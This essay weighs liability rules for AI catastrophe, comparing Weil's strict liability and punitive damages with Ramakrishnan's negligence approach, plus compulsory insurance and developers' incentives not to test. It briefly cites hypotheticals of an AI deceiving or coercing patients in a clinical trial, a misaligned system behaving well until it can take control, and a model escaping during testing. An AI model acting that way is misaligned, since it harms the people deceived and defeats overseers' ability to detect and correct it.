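Large AI developers could pay for a disaster that causes $1 billion in damage, roughly SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives them a reason to prevent one. That reason weakens once the possible harm exceeds the company's assets, and disappears if nobody would survive to sue.

### The Hand formula at the scale of extinction

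US regulatory agencies value a life at about $10 million, according to AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview. At that value, the deaths of all 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion:

8 billion × $10 million = $80,000,000,000,000,000

For a precaution that costs $50 million, the marginal form of the Hand formula gives this break-even reduction in the probability of extinction:

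$50 million ÷ $80 quadrillion ≈ 0.0000000006

The developer would have to take the precaution if it lowered the risk by more than about 6 in 10 billion. Courts tend to award less for a death than the agencies' figure, largely because they don't count what the life was worth to the person who died. But even at $1 million per life, the threshold would be only about 6 in a billion. Counting future generations would lower the threshold.

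Nobody can measure such a small change in risk. Almost any precaution might achieve it, so the formula could make almost any omission negligent. A developer could use the same arithmetic to defend itself, by arguing that the precaution would let a less careful competitor get ahead and so raise the risk by 7 in 10 billion. The result would then depend on two guesses, and the $50 million would hardly matter. The formula is more useful when there is evidence of what a precaution achieves, as with a test that catches a known fault.

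No court could collect the damages either. Gabriel Weil, the law professor, said in the AXRP interview that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. At the agencies' value of about $10 million per death, that would pay for about 1,000 deaths. A million deaths would be a $10 trillion loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) puts the surplus of all US property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion.

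After extinction, there would be no court and nobody to sue. The developer's staff would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but Weil points out that their deaths are a small part of the total loss.

### When the company cannot pay

A developer may take too little care even when the potential harm is far below that scale. Ramakrishnan imagines a company with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. The company can choose among three sets of precautions. The last column of the table shows the cost of each set plus the damages the company can expect to pay under strict liability.

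| Precautions | Cost | Probability of disaster | Cost plus expected harm to everyone | Company's own expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive precautions are best for society. But the company can't lose more than its $5 billion, so with basic precautions it expects to pay only $50 million in damages (1% of $5 billion). Basic precautions are therefore cheapest for the company, but they expose the public to ten times the risk of the comprehensive ones. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Trout reports strong evidence of this effect in studies of environmental damage.

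Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would accept the advanced precautions as reasonable, the company would pay $50 million for them and no damages, less than the $60 million it expects to pay with basic precautions.

However, a court applying the Hand formula to these figures should require the comprehensive precautions, because the extra $150 million prevents $800 million in expected harm. The company would still take only basic precautions, because meeting the standard would cost it $200 million, far more than it expects to lose by ignoring it. Negligence does give a stronger incentive than strict liability, since it lowers the assets above which comprehensive precautions become the cheapest choice from $37.5 billion to $30 billion, but this company is too small for that to change its decision.

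Insolvency also removes a developer's financial reason to limit how bad a disaster could be. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. One disaster would cause $1 trillion in damage and the other $5 trillion. A developer worth less than $1 trillion would lose everything either way, so under strict liability it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Weil makes a similar point in Noema about an AI system that kills a million people and bankrupts its maker.

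### Strict liability and the benefits of AI

Weil nevertheless prefers strict liability. American courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), he argues that courts or legislatures could treat the training and deployment of unpredictable AI systems the same way. Victims would no longer have to identify a precaution that would have prevented their injury, which may be impossible if nobody knows how to make the system safe. The developer, which knows most about the system, would have to decide how much care to take and whether to wait for better safety tools.

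Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm they cause, although they receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a medical chatbot produces $100 million a year in benefits, of which its developer keeps $20 million as profit. Even with every reasonable precaution, its mistakes cause $50 million a year in harm. The chatbot does more good than harm, but under strict liability the developer would lose $30 million a year and withdraw it. Under negligence, a careful developer would owe nothing and could keep it running.

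Weil responds that governments should subsidise useful AI. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work, because a general subsidy wouldn't change how a model responds to a particular question. If a developer had to pay whenever someone harmed themselves using its model's advice on safe doses of a common medicine, it would train the model to avoid questions about doses, however large its subsidy.

Misuse by third parties adds to the problem. A model that teaches programming well will also teach some future hackers, and Ramakrishnan thinks virtually no court would hold its developer strictly liable for their crimes. Weil's rule would cover only abnormally dangerous systems, but courts would have to decide which systems those are. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems to qualify, and one that finds mistakes in simple code does not. A model that finds weaknesses in sophisticated code is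 a harder case because it could help both attackers and defenders. Ramakrishnan argues that courts could classify it only by weighing its risks against the reasons for releasing it, as they already do in negligence cases.

Negligence cases can also reveal what went wrong, because claimants must investigate a company's tests and internal arguments to prove fault. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, for example, alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Under strict liability, a claimant could win without that investigation. Ramakrishnan gives this argument limited weight, since claimants seeking punitive damages would still look for misconduct. His own malfunction doctrine would also let some claimants reach a jury without such evidence.

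Others would decide case by case whether to apply strict liability. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes applying it to every AI harm. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) asks what risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. AI financial advisers fail this test because they can't control market crashes, which hurt many clients at once and are uninsurable. Extinction would be an awkward case for Logue's test because developers can reduce the risk but no insurer can cover it.

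### How carefully and how much

Negligence has the opposite weakness of letting harmful products stay on the market. If the chatbot were worth only $30 million a year in total, it would do more harm than good, but a careful developer would still earn $20 million and owe nothing. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to stop offering it.

Economists distinguish how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. A truck driver who takes a long, scenic route to the shops puts more pedestrians at risk than one who takes the short route. Few judges would let a jury call the detour negligent if he drove carefully, so negligence law gives him little reason to drive less.

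Weil thinks this is a serious gap for AI, because a developer could take every known precaution and still release a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. As he reads current US law, a court can't treat not building or deploying the system as a reasonable precaution.

Ramakrishnan disagrees. Pennsylvania's highest court ruled in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Lord Reid's remark about cricket grounds supports the same principle. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers argued that they had taken reasonable precautions.

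Ramakrishnan is more persuasive on whether to release a dangerous model at all than on how widely to use an acceptable one, where Weil's concern is harder to answer. If a carefully tested agent has the same small chance of failing at every water plant, running it at 1,000 plants instead of 10 multiplies the expected harm by 100. A court that thought it reasonable to run the agent at the first ten plants might never ask whether running it at the other 990 was worth the risk.

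### Punitive damages for disasters that did not happen

Even strict liability can't make a company pay for harm beyond its means. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI is of this kind. He therefore proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the risk, so that developers pay for it before a catastrophe happens.

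*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some into taking part. Some of them become ill and sue. The system was misaligned, and its developer couldn't have been confident that the misalignment would show up in such a limited way. If deploying the system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the developer would owe punitive damages equal to a millionth of the cost of extinction. If that cost is $80 quadrillion, the damages are $80 billion.

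The patients would divide the money. Weil calculates one patient's share, S, as:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm that would be too large to compensate, here $80 billion. CP is the patient's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total expected compensation for everyone. EP measures how closely the patient's injury is connected to the larger danger. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure across all injuries. A patient with a typical injury and a tenth of the total compensation would receive $8 billion in punitive damages.

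The last part of the formula is meant to discourage developers from preventing small, embarrassing incidents without making their systems safer. An injury with little connection to the larger danger adds little to the punitive damages, so the developer saves little by preventing it.

To estimate N, experts would list the ways the system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the probability that the system was capable of it, the probability that it would do it if capable, and the resulting harm. The jury should consider only what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the system. Weil accepts that juries' estimates would be rough, but thinks they would still encourage care if they weren't consistently too high or too low. Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment casts doubt on this, because hindsight pushed people's estimates in one direction.

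The awards could also be too large to collect. Even $80 billion is 16 times the assets of Ramakrishnan's imaginary company. And developers will discount an award by the chance that they never have to pay it. If smaller cases expose only one in ten systems this dangerous, each of those cases would have to cost its developer $800 billion for developers to expect to pay an average of $80 billion per system.

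US law would have to change too. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, the Constitution limits how far they can exceed ordinary compensation, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes.

Weil also acknowledges in *The limits of liability* (2024) that the punitive damages he proposes do not work for dangers that are unlikely to produce smaller warning incidents. If a misaligned system behaved well until it could take control, nobody would have had a reason to sue its developer beforehand.

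### The incentive not to look

Liability can also discourage developers from investigating risks. Ramakrishnan warns that a company's records of its investigation may help claimants prove causation, or prove that the company knew about the danger and so should pay punitive damages. The company can also cite the investigation as evidence of its diligence. Makers of toxic substances have a similar incentive not to test their products, although regulators can require testing.

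Suppose one new model in ten has a fault that will cause $500 million in harm. A $2 million test always finds the fault, and repairing it costs $80 million. Testing every model and repairing the faulty ones costs an average of $10 million per model and prevents $50 million in expected harm, so a developer that doesn't test is negligent. But if victims can prove their case only 15% of the time, a developer that doesn't test expects to pay $7.5 million in damages per model, which is $2.5 million less than testing and repairs would cost.

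The law's objective standard reduces this problem, because not knowing about the danger isn't in itself a defence. But the claimant still has to find out that the company didn't run the test and show that running it would have made a difference.

Strict liability would remove the need to prove fault, but victims would still have to prove that the developer's model had harmed them. If they always won, a developer that didn't test would expect to pay $50 million, so it would test. Proving which model caused the harm is hard if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, because the victims of a cyberattack might never learn which model the attacker used. A company that runs a model on its own servers, however, can keep records of its use.

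If victims could trace the harm only 15% of the time, the developer would again save money by not testing, even under strict liability. Ramakrishnan adds that publishing weights without a good reason might itself be negligent, so the negligence rule, unlike strict liability, gives developers some reason to choose the traceable option.

Weil's punitive damages might strengthen a developer's incentive not to investigate risks, because its own risk estimates would be obvious evidence for N. His rule that juries should also count what the developer should have known limits this effect, but an estimate in the company's files is much easier to prove than one it should have made.

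Legislators could instead protect safety reports, as aviation regulators do when they waive penalties for pilots who report their own mistakes. If claimants couldn't use a developer's reports in court, writing them would carry less legal risk for the company. But this would not make the company repair what it found. In the example, a developer with complete protection could find the fault and leave it unrepaired, because the repair costs $80 million and the developer would expect to pay only $75 million in damages (15% of $500 million). The victims would also lose some of their best evidence.

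Mandatory testing deals with the problem more directly. On the same figures, a fine of more than $2.5 million would be enough to deter a developer from skipping the test if the regulator always noticed. But a developer could still choose an easy test or stop testing once the results looked good, so somebody independent would have to check the testing.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could also impose extra damages on a developer that harms someone and did not investigate or disclose the harm, or did not employ independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, the company's directors could be personally liable. He doubts that these penalties would fully offset the incentive not to look for harm.

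*Catastrophic Liability* is more optimistic about records. It cites interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers about the nuclear industry, which suggested that thorough documentation can reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to obtain. This is compatible with Ramakrishnan's concern, because records help a company that acted on what it found and hurt one that didn't. As an example of what may happen without these incentives, the paper describes Japan's system of nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster in 2011, which encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious safety problems persisted even though companies followed the formal procedures.

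### Compulsory insurance

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance against losses it would never pay, so Weil and Trout would both make some insurance compulsory. The company would then pay regular premiums for the risk of a disaster, and it could lower them by being careful if the insurer could see what it was doing.

Insurance would lead the company with $5 billion in assets to take advanced precautions only if it had enough cover. If an insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out, and lowered the premium for better precautions, a company with $20 billion of cover would effectively have $25 billion at stake. Advanced precautions would then be its cheapest choice, at $175 million including the premium and its own expected losses, compared with $260 million for basic ones. With only $2 billion of cover, basic precautions would still be cheapest.

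Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, estimates that insurers can offer one company at most about $20 billion in coverage. The largest technology companies could pay that much themselves, so insurance would do little to help them pay for a larger disaster. Trout thinks insurance could help more with other causes of carelessness. Developers are racing for market share, their founders may be overconfident, and each has little reason to pay for safety research that its competitors can copy.

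Insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for the damage. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when insurers correct more carelessness than they create. They can do this by inspecting companies, requiring precautions and funding research. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and bases premiums partly on the results.

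The design of the requirement would therefore matter a great deal. Trout compares two versions.

| | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Risks covered | Mostly small and frequent harms | Named catastrophic risks, including attacks with biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure |
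| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Insurer | Any, including the developer's own subsidiary | A financially strong outside insurer |

The weaker version would change little, because the largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries, and insurers could exclude the worst disasters. The stronger version would put more pressure on an insurer to understand those disasters, but ordinary insurers might refuse to take part. Based on conversations with them, Trout expects few to offer much more than $500 million of cover. Governments might therefore have to encourage developers to set up a jointly owned insurer, or force existing insurers to share the risk.

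A jointly owned insurer could borrow engineers from its members and pay for safety research that benefits all of them. This is the main advantage of the stronger version, since the premium for $2 billion of cover might not be enough to change a company's choices.

It is uncertain whether insurers could price the risk. Trout finds that they have coped fairly well with cyberattacks, which they knew about but found hard to predict, and badly with dangers they hadn't considered, such as the September 11 attacks and long pandemic lockdowns. Premiums based only on simple facts such as a company's size may discourage the company from doing as much business, but they will not reward it for being careful.

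Trout also thinks insurance works better with strict liability than with negligence. Under negligence, an insurer can save money by helping its customers avoid blame instead of preventing harm. A single insurer covering the whole industry might oppose research into better precautions, because these could raise the standard of care for all its customers. These drawbacks should be weighed against Ramakrishnan's argument that negligence gives nearly insolvent companies a better incentive.

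The nuclear industry goes further by placing liability on the plant's operator alone. Insurers can then concentrate their money on covering the operator instead of covering every supplier separately, which should lower premiums. According to *Catastrophic Liability*, the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits liability to the maximum insurance available to the industry. This helps victims receive money quickly after an accident, but damages above the limit remain unpaid.

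AI is harder to fit into this arrangement because several companies may modify and deploy the same model, whereas a nuclear plant has one operator. If the original developer paid for all the harm, a business that removed the model's safeguards would have less reason to be careful. The arrangement would suit disasters that begin inside a developer's buildings, such as the theft of a model or its escape during testing, because one company controls the precautions there.

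### Why liability needs regulation before harm occurs

None of these rules can make a company pay for extinction, and most depend on something going wrong first. Ramakrishnan adds that liability can make a company more dangerous after a disaster. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it might rush to release a more powerful system in the hope of earning enough to survive. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. This risk is one reason Ramakrishnan wants outside checks on developers before anyone is hurt.

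Weil has more confidence in liability. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) rejects the view that liability should mainly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil told the AXRP podcast that governments don't know which steps would make advanced AI safe, and that even the leading developers don't fully know, so the law should give developers a reason to find out. He accepts that specific safety rules could help, as long as they don't replace the right to sue.

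But he also lists problems that liability can't solve. It doesn't reward a company for safety research that benefits everyone, and it has little influence on governments that build or use AI. Developers could move abroad, where a court might struggle to collect from them. And if a company publishes research that helps its competitors catch up, and the leaders rush as a result, no victim could realistically sue that company for the harm that follows.

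Weil's own proposals also depend on regulation. Harvard College (2026) describes a talk in which he would argue for compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A company could not train or deploy an advanced system until an insurer agreed to cover it. A government would have to decide which systems need insurance, measure what they can do and stop uninsured companies before anyone has been hurt.
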